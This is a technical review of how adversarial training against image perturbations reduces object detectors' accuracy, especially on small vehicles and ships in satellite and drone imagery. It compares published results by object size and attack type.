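# Why adversarial training erodes detection of small objects in overhead imagery

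## What are adversarial training and small-object detection?

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image, drawing a box around each one and naming its class. Adversarial training makes a detector more resistant to images that someone has altered to make it fail, usually too slightly for a person to notice, by training it on images altered in the same way. Armed forces and coastguards use detectors to look for vehicles, aircraft and vessels in overhead imagery, the pictures that satellites, aircraft and drones take from above. Adversarial training reduces a detector's accuracy on ordinary images, and accuracy on overhead targets is already low because most of them cover so few pixels.

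### How many pixels a target covers

The ground sample distance of an overhead image is the length on the ground that one pixel covers. A car 4.5 m long spans 15 pixels at a ground sample distance of 0.3 m and 9 pixels at 0.5 m. If the car is 1.8 m wide, its box holds about 90 pixels in the sharper image and about 32 in the coarser one. (A car parked diagonally needs a larger upright box, roughly 15 pixels square at 0.3 m, but more than half of that box is road.)

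Most research on detectors uses COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, and its size classes have become the common standard. According to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), an object is small if its box covers fewer than 32×32 pixels, medium from there up to 96×96, and large beyond that. At a ground sample distance of 0.3 m, the car covers less than a tenth of the 32×32-pixel threshold. It would leave the small class only at about 9 cm.

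Object sizes in real datasets are consistent with this arithmetic. The xView dataset holds about a million labelled objects in WorldView-3 satellite images at 0.3 m per pixel, according to *Remote Sensing Object Detection Meets Deep Learning* (2023). DOTA, which draws on Google Earth and other sources, has finer resolution. *cofga* (2021), which introduces another aerial dataset, puts the typical ground sample distance of DOTA version 1.5 at 15 cm and counts about 380,000 vehicles among that version's 470,000 objects. A 4.5 m car is 30 pixels long at that resolution, and the original *DOTA* (2017) paper gives the same figure for its smaller vehicles. Bridges in the same dataset reach 1,200 pixels.

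The table gives the mean object size in eight datasets, measured as the square root of the bounding box's area in pixels. The two figures for everyday photographs come from *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), and the rest come from *Detecting tiny objects in aerial images* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022).

| Dataset | Kind of image | Mean object size (pixels) |
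|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | everyday photographs | 156.6 |
| COCO | everyday photographs | 99.5 |
| DIOR | overhead | 65.7 |
| DOTA-v1.0 | overhead | 55.3 |
| VisDrone | drone | 35.8 |
| xView | satellite | 34.9 |
| DOTA-v1.5 | overhead | 34.0 |
| AI-TOD-v2 | overhead, tiny objects | 12.7 |

Several of these means are just above COCO's threshold of 32 pixels, but most overhead objects are smaller than the means suggest because a few very large objects raise the average. In DOTA-v1.0, the standard deviation, 63.1 pixels, exceeds the mean. The share of objects between 10 and 50 pixels high is a better guide to typical size. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) reports this share as 77% for DOTA-v2.0 and 43% for COCO.

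AI-TOD-v2 is the extreme case because its makers assembled it from other overhead datasets to study tiny objects. About 86% of its objects are smaller than 16 pixels, about 98% are smaller than 32, and roughly 87% are vehicles. People also struggle to label objects this small. When Xu and colleagues had experts and trained volunteers relabel the collection, the new labels covered about 52,000 more objects than the first round of annotators had marked.

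### How a detector works, and how researchers score it

A detector has two main parts. The first is the backbone, a neural network that turns the image into features. Developers usually train it first to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and then train the whole detector on images with boxes marking the objects. The backbone outputs feature maps, which are grids in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region of the image. A map's stride is the number of image pixels between neighbouring cells. At a stride of 8, the finest that YOLO detectors normally use, a 15-pixel car spans about two cells and a 9-pixel car about one. At a stride of 32, either car spans less than half a cell. Most modern detectors therefore use a feature pyramid, a set of maps at different resolutions, and look for small objects on the finest map.

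The second part, the head, uses the feature maps to predict boxes and score each box for every class. One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO predict boxes densely over the whole map in a single pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first pick out promising regions, then classify them and adjust their edges. Both then use non-maximum suppression to delete boxes that largely overlap a higher-scoring one. Transformer-based detectors such as DETR output a set of boxes directly. *TOGBench* (2026) traces the development of all three types and observes that small objects remained hard to detect in each, since an object of a few pixels carries little appearance information and is easy to lose against its background.

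Researchers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted box for the 15×6-pixel car is the right size but one pixel too far right and one too low, the boxes share 14 × 5 = 70 pixels and together cover 90 + 90 − 70 = 110, so the IoU is 0.64. If it is two pixels too far right and two too low, the IoU is 52/128, or 0.41. That is below the usual minimum of 0.5, so the detector has missed the car.

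Average precision (AP) summarizes these judgments in one number. For each class, the evaluator sorts all the detector's boxes by score and goes down the list. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a true object enough and no earlier box has been matched to that object. After each box, the evaluator computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

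Suppose there are four cars and the detector returns five boxes. From highest score to lowest, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 as the detector finds its first three cars, and the fourth car, which it misses, counts as 0. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, about 0.69, which researchers usually write as 69. The missed car lowers the AP by 25 points, and the false alarm in third place lowers it by about 6.

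AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5. COCO's headline AP is stricter because it averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The misplaced box in the example above passes only the first three. The mean over all classes is often called mAP. AP_S, AP_M and AP_L are the same measure restricted to small, medium and large objects.

### Perturbations, and training against them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model give a wrong output. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most any pixel value may change on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 4, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. Experiments on COCO commonly use 4 or 8, and those on PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark of everyday photographs, mostly use 8.

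The standard way to find a damaging perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is, by adjusting the model's weights. PGD leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. It calculates, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would increase the loss, moves every pixel a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats:

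$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_t} \mathcal{L})\big)$$

Here δ is the perturbation, α the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, tried four step sizes and found that the attack was strongest when the step was a quarter of the perturbation budget. Earlier papers had used steps as large as the whole budget. With 20 steps at ε = 8, their attack cut the AP50 of an undefended Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC from 80.4 to 0.1.

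Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. In the form that Li and colleagues give, it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}_d\big(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}+\delta),\, y, \mathbf{b}\big)\Big]$$

The formula reads from the inside out. For an image **x** with true classes y and true boxes **b**, the inner part looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the detector f as wrong as possible. The outer part adjusts the detector's weights θ so that, on average over the training images, even this worst case produces a small loss. What distinguishes detection from classification is the loss itself, which has two parts:

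$$\mathcal{L}_d = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

The first part of the detection loss penalises wrong classes and the second penalises badly placed boxes. Each is a sum over the objects in the image, and an attacker can target either one.

Zhang and Wang introduced adversarial training for detectors in 2019 with *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*. They found that the classification loss and the box loss often push a given pixel in different directions, so an attack on their sum mixes conflicting changes. They therefore made two perturbed copies of each image, one to attack each loss, and trained on the copy with the higher total loss. This worked well in their own tests, but Li and colleagues later repeated the comparison with the finer PGD steps and found no significant advantage over attacking the sum.

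The inner search takes a lot of computation because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network before the weights change. "Free" adversarial training avoids most of that computation by using one backward pass to get the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It updates both at once and replays the same batch of images several times while the perturbation builds up. Li and colleagues replayed each batch four times and reported robustness comparable to full PGD training, with computation close to that of ordinary training.

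Developers can also apply adversarial training earlier, while the backbone is learning to classify ImageNet photographs. This is called adversarial pre-training. Li and colleagues say they do part of the work on ImageNet because adversarial training needs a great deal of data and detection datasets are smaller.

### The price on ordinary images

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unperturbed images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on images perturbed within the budget. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. It reduced the clean mAP of Zhang and Wang's SSD detector from 72.1 to 48.0 on PASCAL VOC and from 39.8 to 27.8 on COCO. The absolute loss on COCO was half that on VOC (12.0 points against 24.1), but the relative loss, measured as a share of the starting accuracy, was nearly equal (30% against 33%). The result of a comparison can therefore depend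 on which measure it uses, especially when the starting accuracy is low, as it is for small objects.

Later papers tend to repeat a figure from *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022), which reports a drop of "nearly 30%" on clean PASCAL VOC images, from 77.5 to 48.0. That is 29.5 points, or 38% in relative terms. The comparison is loose because the 48.0 is Zhang and Wang's result, and their own undefended detector scored 72.1.

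Dong and colleagues designed a detector, RobustDet, to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training by using different weights for clean and perturbed images. When Li and colleagues tested the released model, its clean accuracy held up at 75.4, but its AP50 against PGD with small steps was 0.7. Dong and colleagues had reported 41.5, and a detector with no defence scored 1.3. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still ranks RobustDet above conventional adversarial training on both clean and perturbed images, but it relies on the original, weaker tests.

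Better training has reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images but not eliminated it. In Li and colleagues' experiments on PASCAL VOC, a normally trained Faster R-CNN had a clean AP50 of 80.4. Adversarial training lowered this to 58.5 when it started from an ordinary backbone and to 69.7 when it started from an adversarially pre-trained one.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy in image classification, where the method is older and far more developed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with normally trained ones. Its 30 ImageNet models, trained for ε = 4, averaged 8.5 points less clean accuracy than the same architectures with normal training, and only one was more accurate, by 0.4 points.

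Much smaller losses in clean accuracy have also been reported. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, fine-tuned a YOLOv3 detector on attacked images. Its clean mAP fell from 75.8 to between 75.4 and 68.7, depending on the attack. But they used a fixed set of images prepared with published attacks, which is less demanding than the min-max formula, where the perturbation changes along with the model. Stronger perturbations also lowered clean accuracy more in their results. Training on one attack lowered it by 0.4 points at the mildest setting and 7.1 at the strongest.

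On most days, a defence user depends on the detector's accuracy on clean images, because nearly every image a reconnaissance system processes is clean, and a vehicle the detector misses there is missing from whatever the analyst does next. A rough calculation shows how common attacks would have to be for adversarial training to be worthwhile. Starting from an ordinary backbone, it lowered the AP of Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN by 21.9 points on clean images and raised it by 18.9 points under the attack on its classification loss. If accuracy simply averaged over the two kinds of image, the hardened detector would be better only where more than about 54% of all images were under attack. With the adversarially pre-trained backbone, the loss is 10.7 points and the gain is 32.1, so the break-even share drops to 25%. AP does not average this neatly, and an opponent would choose to perturb the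 images that matter most, so the true break-even share is lower for a user who fears a few decisive deceptions. It would have to be far lower for adversarial training to be worthwhile when attacks are rare.

How rare these attacks are depends on what an attacker must be able to do. A perturbation spread over the whole image exists only as pixel values, so the attacker needs access to the digital image, either between the sensor and the detector or in the archive. The most damaging versions are also white-box attacks, which require the detector's weights. An attacker without them has to build the perturbation on a substitute model, and Winter and colleagues found that such perturbations often transfer poorly to recent transformer-based detectors.

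An attacker can target a detector without access to the image by fixing a printed patch to the roof of a car. The camera photographs the patch along with everything else, and the detector may then miss the car. *ARMOR* (2026) trains aerial detectors against such patches and measures an attack by how far it lowers the detector's confidence in cars that are actually present.

A patch can change pixels by any amount but covers only a small area, while a perturbation under the budget ε can change every pixel but only slightly, so protection against one may not protect against the other. *LipSSD* (2026) calls adversarial training the most common empirical defence for detectors, but cautions that it usually depends on a specific attack objective, budget and loss, and may not transfer to attacks not used in training. An operator whose realistic threat is a painted roof could therefore train against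 whole-image perturbations, lose accuracy on clean images, and still be vulnerable to the patch.

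## Do small objects really lose more accuracy than large ones?

Small objects lose a larger share of their accuracy to adversarial training than large objects do, but they lose fewer AP points. Both results come from COCO experiments that Li and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. No later work appears to break down this loss by object size in as much detail.

### What adversarial training costs at each size

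Li and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO's 118,287 training images and tested them on 5,000 others. The detectors were the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the transformer-based DN-DETR, and FCOS, a one-stage detector that doesn't use the template boxes ("anchors") that many others adjust. All three had the same backbone design, ResNet-50, so they differ mostly in the parts that do the detecting.

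Each detector had a normally trained version and an adversarially trained version with a perturbation budget of ε = 4. The adversarial versions in the table started from an adversarially pre-trained backbone and then went through "free" adversarial training. The figures are COCO's averaged AP on clean images, and the last two columns are calculated from them by subtraction and division.

| Detector | Object size | AP, normal training | AP, adversarial training | Points lost | Share lost |
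|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 9.3 | 38% |
| | medium | 44.1 | 32.4 | 11.7 | 27% |
| | large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 11.9 | 23% |
| FCOS | small | 26.4 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 38% |
| | medium | 45.5 | 33.2 | 12.3 | 27% |
| | large | 54.4 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 25% |
| DN-DETR | small | 19.4 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 36% |
| | medium | 45.6 | 34.1 | 11.5 | 25% |
| | large | 62.0 | 49.6 | 12.4 | 20% |

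All three detectors lost 36–38% of their AP on small objects and 20–25% on large ones. Measured in AP points, however, they lost more on large objects. Faster R-CNN lost 9.3 points on small objects and 11.9 on large ones, and DN-DETR lost slightly more than half as many points on small objects as on large ones. Medium objects fell in between on both measures.

Li and colleagues also trained versions that started from an ordinary backbone, as earlier researchers had done. These lost more accuracy at every object size than the adversarially pre-trained versions in the table. Faster R-CNN lost 46% of its small-object AP and 39% of its large-object AP, FCOS lost 53% and 46%, and DN-DETR lost 45% and 28%. The gap between small and large objects was about as wide as in the table for DN-DETR, but narrower for Faster R-CNN and FCOS, because adversarial pre-training recovered far more of their accuracy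 on large objects than on small ones. Small objects therefore lost the larger share in all six comparisons, but for Faster R-CNN and FCOS the size of the gap depends on the training recipe. Measured in AP points, Faster R-CNN lost more on large objects (20.7) than on small ones (11.2).

Two older results fit this pattern, though neither study measured the loss by object size. Zhang and Wang listed images with small objects among the cases their adversarially trained detectors still got wrong, and noted that ordinary detectors struggle with them too. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) describes a way of using adversarial examples to raise a detector's accuracy on clean images, but the gains were mainly on large and medium objects.

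COCO's small objects are also larger when they reach the detector than their label suggests, because the size classes refer to the original image and Li and colleagues enlarged each image until its shorter side measured 800 pixels. A 640×480 photograph grows by two-thirds, so an object 32 pixels wide in the original covers about 53 pixels when it reaches the backbone. A 15-pixel car in an unenlarged satellite image is near the bottom of the range that AP_S averages over, so the COCO figures may understate how much accuracy detectors lose on such cars.

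The size of the loss also depends on the IoU threshold. Across all object sizes, adversarial training reduced Faster R-CNN's AP by 21% at an IoU of 0.5 and by 28% at 0.75. FCOS and DN-DETR also lost a larger share at the stricter threshold. Some of the loss therefore comes from badly placed boxes on objects that the detector still finds. For an analyst who only needs to know that a vehicle is there, the effective loss is closer to the AP50 figure. Li and colleagues report size classes only for the averaged AP, so the gap between small and large objects at an IoU of 0.5 is unknown. It could well be smaller, since a small box loses far more overlap than a large one from an error of a pixel or two.

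### Points or percentages?

The loss in points is the right measure for someone deciding whether to deploy the hardened detector. A port authority that cares equally about detecting large cargo ships and small patrol boats would lose slightly more points on the cargo ships after adversarial training. The remaining AP also matters, and it is much lower for small objects. After adversarial training, Faster R-CNN scores 15.0 on small objects and 40.7 on large ones.

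The answer can depend on the number of targets in each class. Suppose an image archive contains 900 small vehicles and 100 large ones, and treat AP very roughly as the share of objects the detector finds. Faster R-CNN then loses about 84 small vehicles and 12 large ones. The loss rate is lower for small vehicles, but they make up nearly nine in ten of the lost detections. The exact numbers mean little because AP is not a count of detections, but most overhead archives are at least as lopsided as this one.

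Percentage losses are a better measure than point losses of whether adversarial training affects small objects differently, because Faster R-CNN starts with only 24.3 points of AP on small objects and 52.6 on large ones. Its overall AP fell by 26%, from 40.5 to 29.9. If it had lost the same 26% at every object size, it would have lost 6.4 points on small objects and 13.8 on large ones, and the point losses alone would have suggested that large objects suffered more. It actually lost 9.3 points on small objects, about three more than a uniform loss predicts, and 11.9 on large ones, about two fewer.

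Other researchers use percentages for the same reason. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, measure a detector's "relative robustness" as the share of its clean accuracy that survives when they degrade the images:

$$\text{relative robustness} = 1 - \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{noise}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

They chose it because it does not depend on the detector's initial accuracy, so it can be used to compare models and datasets. This also makes it suitable for comparing object sizes.

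Percentage losses can mislead when the starting accuracy is very low. A class that drops from 2 AP to 1 has lost half its accuracy, but the detector was already useless on it. This problem is mild in the table above, because the normally trained detectors score between 19 and 26 AP on COCO's small objects. It is worse under attack, where most small-object scores are in single figures.

### What survives an attack

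Li and colleagues attacked their detectors with 20 steps of PGD in three ways: on the classification loss, on the box loss, and on both at once with a weighting for how common each class is. The results for normally trained detectors show almost nothing about the effect of object size, because the attacks removed nearly all accuracy in every size category. The highest score any of these detectors kept was 5.1, for DN-DETR on large objects under the box attack.

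The adversarially trained detectors kept enough accuracy to compare. The table gives each detector's AP under each attack and, in brackets, that AP as a share of the detector's own clean AP.

| Detector | Object size | Clean AP | Classification attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | small | 15.0 | 5.6 (37%) | 9.7 (65%) | 6.2 (41%) |
| | medium | 32.4 | 14.9 (46%) | 21.3 (66%) | 15.7 (48%) |
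| | large | 40.7 | 22.2 (55%) | 27.7 (68%) | 22.4 (55%) |
| FCOS | small | 16.4 | 6.4 (39%) | 14.0 (85%) | 6.0 (37%) |
| | medium | 33.2 | 16.0 (48%) | 29.9 (90%) | 15.4 (46%) |
| | large | 40.8 | 22.4 (55%) | 36.4 (89%) | 21.5 (53%) |
| DN-DETR | small | 12.5 | 5.3 (42%) | 8.2 (66%) | 4.9 (39%) |
| | medium | 34.1 | 17.7 (52%) | 25.7 (75%) | 16.6 (49%) |
| | large | 49.6 | 26.7 (54%) | 41.9 (84%) | 25.9 (52%) |

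Under the classification attack, small objects kept 37–42% of their clean AP and large objects about 55%. The combined attack gave a similar picture.

In two of the three detectors, the box attack reduced accuracy on small objects only slightly more than on large ones. Faster R-CNN kept 65% of its AP on small objects and 68% on large ones, and FCOS kept 85% and 89%. This is surprising, because a small box can tolerate little displacement. It suggests that the extra fragility of small objects in these two detectors comes mostly from the class scores, which determine whether the detector recognises an object at all. An error analysis by Li and colleagues is consistent with this, although it does not separate objects by size. In that analysis, the classification attack mainly made the detectors miss objects or mistake background for objects. DN-DETR is the exception, keeping 66% on small objects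 and 84% on large ones under the box attack. It is also the only one of the three that uses a single feature map instead of a pyramid.

Adversarial training and the attack each reduce accuracy, and the losses compound. Under the classification attack, an adversarially trained detector's AP was 23–27% of the normally trained detector's clean AP on small objects and 41–43% on large ones.

This changes the previous section's estimate of how common attacks must be before adversarial training is worthwhile. On small objects, adversarial training lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by 9.3 points on clean images and raised it by 5.6 under the classification attack, so the adversarially trained detector is better only when more than about 62% of images are attacked. On large objects, the detector lost 11.9 points and gained 22.1, which puts the break-even share at 35%. Across the three detectors, the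 break-even share is 57–62% for small objects and 32–39% for large ones, though the earlier caveats still apply. Adversarial training is less worthwhile for small objects, even though they lose fewer points on clean images, because it protects them much less against attack.

### Does robustness simply follow clean accuracy?

Li and colleagues concluded from these tables that a detector's robustness on objects of a given size depends on its clean accuracy at that size. Their example was DN-DETR, which is much better on large objects than the other two detectors both before and after an attack. If they are right, detectors do badly on small objects under attack because small objects are hard to detect in the first place, and size has no further effect.

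For small, medium and large objects, the three detectors with the highest clean AP after adversarial training also had the three highest APs under the classification attack, in the same order.

Under the classification attack, small objects keep a clearly smaller share of their clean AP than larger ones do, so robustness is not strictly proportional to clean accuracy. The rule "AP under attack = 0.61 × clean AP − 3.3" fits much better than a proportional one, coming within 1.6 points of all nine results for this attack. Under this rule, the attack removes a fixed 3.3 points as well as a proportion of clean AP, and the fixed loss takes a larger share when clean AP is low. The rule leaves 39% of a clean AP of 15 and 53% of a clean AP of 40.

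So clean accuracy could account for nearly the whole pattern, but nine results cannot show that it does, because size and clean accuracy rise together in all of them. Separating the two would require small objects that a detector finds easily or large ones that it finds with difficulty. The closest comparison in Li and colleagues' data is between two FCOS detectors. One, with a newer backbone, had a clean AP of 20.1 on small objects and kept 43% of it under the classification attack. The other, trained from an ordinary backbone, had a clean AP of 24.3 on medium objects and kept 45%. With clean accuracy roughly matched, the effect of size almost disappears. But the first detector's stronger backbone would raise the share it kept, so the comparison overstates how much accuracy is kept on small objects.

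Evidence from outside COCO suggests instead that small objects do lose more accuracy. *LipSSD* describes a detector whose layers limit how far a small change in the input can change the output. Its tests include LARD, a set of flight-simulator images that usually contain one very small runway each, and KITTI, a set of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians of varying size. Both sets were resized to 1024×1024 pixels. Under an attack on its classification loss, an ordinary SSD detector fell from 95.1 to 2.6 on LARD and from 79.8 to 22.9 on KITTI. The LipSSD detector fell from 94.8 to 22.4 on LARD, keeping 24% of its accuracy, and from 76.8 to 65.3 on KITTI, keeping 85%.

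If robustness depended only on clean accuracy, the runways should have been more robust than the objects in KITTI. They are the missing case, small objects that a detector finds easily, yet they were far more vulnerable than KITTI's larger, harder-to-detect objects. The comparison is loose because the datasets differ in much more than object size, and neither detector had gone through adversarial training. The attack budget also limited the total change across the image, not the change to each pixel, so an attacker could concentrate all of it on a single runway but had to spread it over several objects in a street scene. Even so, the runways' vulnerability despite a clean score of 95 is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness depends only on clean accuracy.

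### Small objects in detectors without adversarial training

Undefended detectors also tend to lose more accuracy on small objects, if the attack is weak enough to leave some accuracy to measure. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated perturbations with ε = 10 using one group of detectors, then tested the perturbed COCO images on others. Such transferred attacks do much less damage than white-box ones. The table covers some of the 23 detectors for which they reported results by object size, with attacks generated using Faster R-CNN (with a ResNet-50 backbone) and YOLOv3. Each figure is the percentage of clean mAP that the detector lost.

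| Detector | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 (used to build the attack) | 37.3 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet-53 (used to build the attack) | 20.8 | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 27.2 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| RTMDet-L | 17.1 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| GLIP, Swin-L | 13.0 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B | 11.9 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

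Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with attacks generated from two other groups of detectors, which makes 69 comparisons between small and large objects. Small objects lost a larger share of their accuracy in 66 of them. All three exceptions were versions of YOLOv3.

These are relative losses, and the choice of measure matters here as it did for adversarial training. Applying the first row's percentages to the clean scores of Li and colleagues' normally trained Faster R-CNN gives a loss of about 9 points on small objects and 14.5 on large ones. This conversion is rough because the two teams used different trained models. The choice of measure also affects the comparison between old and new detectors. Measured as a difference, the gap between small and large objects is narrower in recent models such as GLIP and Grounding DINO, which learned from text as well as images, as Nguyen and colleagues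 observed. It is about 10 percentage points for Grounding DINO and 14 for the ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN. Measured as a ratio, the gap is wider, because small objects lost eight times the share that large objects lost in Grounding DINO and only twice the share in Faster R-CNN. The newer models are much harder to attack on large objects but have improved less on small ones.

Nguyen and colleagues knew of no research on attacks or defences that dealt specifically with small objects, and they recommended that others study the topic.

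Ordinary image degradation has a similar effect. Pathak and colleagues tested six detectors that take the names of the objects to find as text. On pixelated COCO images, the detectors kept more of their accuracy on objects of at least 96×96 pixels than on objects of 32×32 pixels or fewer. This result is almost inevitable because pixelation shrinks the image and then enlarges it again. At the third of five levels, it shrinks each side by a factor of eight, which reduces a 32-pixel-wide object to 4 pixels and a 96-pixel-wide object to 12. An adversarial perturbation does not remove detail in this way, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks.

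In their tests, detectors were very robust in images with one or two objects, but robustness dropped as the number rose above three, levelling off at around ten. Small objects often come in groups, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from crowding. Crowding may also explain part of the difference they found between datasets. When images were heavily pixelated, detectors kept about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13, a collection of 13 datasets, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. ODinW-13 has a smaller share of very small objects (about 10%, against 42% in COCO), but it also has a larger share of images with a single object (about half, against 12%).

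Li and colleagues' size classes do not separate size from crowding either. An overhead image of a car park or a harbour has both small objects and crowding, so which one is responsible may not matter to someone using the image. It does matter when choosing a remedy, because enlarging the image makes each object bigger but does not make the scene less crowded.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers 61 published detectors under PGD and a related attack. Its main analysis ranks them by overall mAP, but on COCO it also records mAP for small, medium and large objects. These public results could be used to check whether Nguyen and colleagues' pattern holds when the attacker has the detector's weights, though only at attack budgets small enough to leave the detectors some accuracy. They would not measure the accuracy lost through adversarial training, which requires comparing normally and adversarially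 trained versions of the same detector.

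## What has been measured on satellite and drone images?

No published study appears to report separately how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on small and large objects in overhead images, so the pattern found on COCO has not been checked directly on such images. A few teams have adversarially trained detectors on overhead datasets, but they report only averages over all objects. Two other teams tested detectors on vehicles at different distances, which changes a vehicle's size in the image without changing the vehicle, but they did not adversarially train those detectors.

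### Adversarial training on overhead datasets

The most detailed results come from Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Object Detector with Consistency Regularization in Remote Sensing Images*. They trained SSD detectors on three datasets. HRSC contains 2,976 ships in Google Earth images with a ground sample distance of 0.4 to 2 m, so a 100 m ship is 50 to 250 pixels long. UCAS-AOD contains 14,596 vehicles and planes in 1,510 aerial images. DIOR contains 192,472 objects of 20 kinds, including vehicles, ships, airports and dams.

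Each detector was tested against four attacks: PGD on the classification loss, PGD on the box loss, and two others from earlier work on detectors. The PGD attacks used 20 steps and a budget of ε = 8. All scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

The detector is a modified RobustDet, with redesigned filters that adapt to each image and an added decoder that rebuilds the clean image from the network's features. During training, an extra loss penalises the network when its predictions for the rebuilt image differ from those for the original.

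On HRSC, RobustDet scored 81.0 on clean images but only 10.9 to 13.5 under the four attacks, so it kept 13–17% of its clean accuracy. Li, Fang and colleagues report that their own detector improved on RobustDet by 2.3% on clean images and by 4.5–5.9% under attack. Even if these gains are points rather than percentages, their detector scored only about 83 on clean images and 15 to 19 under attack. Changing the backbone did not help much, as the baseline with ResNet-50 scored 84.2 on clean images and 12.2 to 14.8 under attack.

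These scores are much lower than the 41.5 that Dong and colleagues reported for RobustDet on PASCAL VOC. Small objects are unlikely to be the reason, because most ships in HRSC are not small. A shortage of training data is more plausible, because adversarial training needs a lot of data and Li, Fang and colleagues had 436 training images for HRSC, against more than 118,000 in COCO. The true robustness may be lower still, because they kept the test settings of earlier papers, and RobustDet's robustness on PASCAL VOC almost vanished when Li, Chen and Hu attacked it with finer steps.

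The HRSC results also show little about how adversarial training affects accuracy on clean images. Li, Fang and colleagues describe their detector's clean accuracy as comparable to that of an ordinary SSD. Because it lost so little clean accuracy and gained so little robustness, it barely made the trade-off that the COCO detectors did, and its results cannot show which objects that trade-off would make harder to detect.

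On the other two datasets the improvements over RobustDet were smaller, at most 4.3% under attack on UCAS-AOD and 1.6% on DIOR. Li, Fang and colleagues attribute DIOR's difficulty to its complex scenes, many classes, and mix of crowded and isolated objects. They acknowledge poor accuracy on some of its small objects and describe small targets with few examples as an unsolved problem for adversarial training.

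Ci, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used DIOR in *Multi-task class-aware adversarial training for remote sensing object detection robustness*. They trained the detector against joint attacks on its class, box and confidence outputs, with a class-aware loss to balance robustness across object classes. They report substantial gains in mAP under PGD and high accuracy on clean images.

mAP can hide a large loss on small objects because it gives every class the same weight. Vehicles and ships make up a tenth of the score on DIOR, however many of them the images contain. If adversarial training lowered AP by 20 points on both classes and left the other 18 unchanged, mAP would fall by only 2 points. A reconnaissance user who looks mainly for vehicles and ships would see almost the full 20-point loss.

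Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images*, moved adversarial training to pre-training. Their backbone learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of attacked images. On three datasets, this gave better accuracy on both clean and attacked images than earlier pre-training methods, whether or not the detector was also adversarially trained afterward.

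This is the most encouraging result for overhead imagery, where unlabelled images are plentiful and labels are scarce. But the comparison is with other ways of pre-training, so it doesn't show that adversarial training no longer harms detection. On COCO, adversarial pre-training helped Faster R-CNN and FCOS much more on large objects than on small ones, and the same could be true for overhead imagery.

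### Figures that come from elsewhere

The aerial defence paper *ARMOR* mentions a 36% fall in clean mAP from adversarial training, but this figure comes from Zhang and Wang's 2019 paper, which used everyday photographs, so it is not evidence about overhead images. The figure is somewhat higher than the relative losses of their SSD detector, so it may refer to another of their detectors.

Much of the work on attacking overhead detectors uses patches instead of whole-image perturbations, which helps explain why so few measurements exist. The benchmark *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (2023) includes four attacks on aerial detectors, all of them patches, and also tests printed patches in the real world. Li, Fang and colleagues note that attacks on overhead targets often use patches.

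*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), a maritime study, reports that an optical detector's normal accuracy fell slightly after images with adversarial patches were added to its training data. The 197 added images made up about 10% of the total. This was a mild form of adversarial training because the attacked images were fixed in advance, as they were for Winter and colleagues' YOLOv3.

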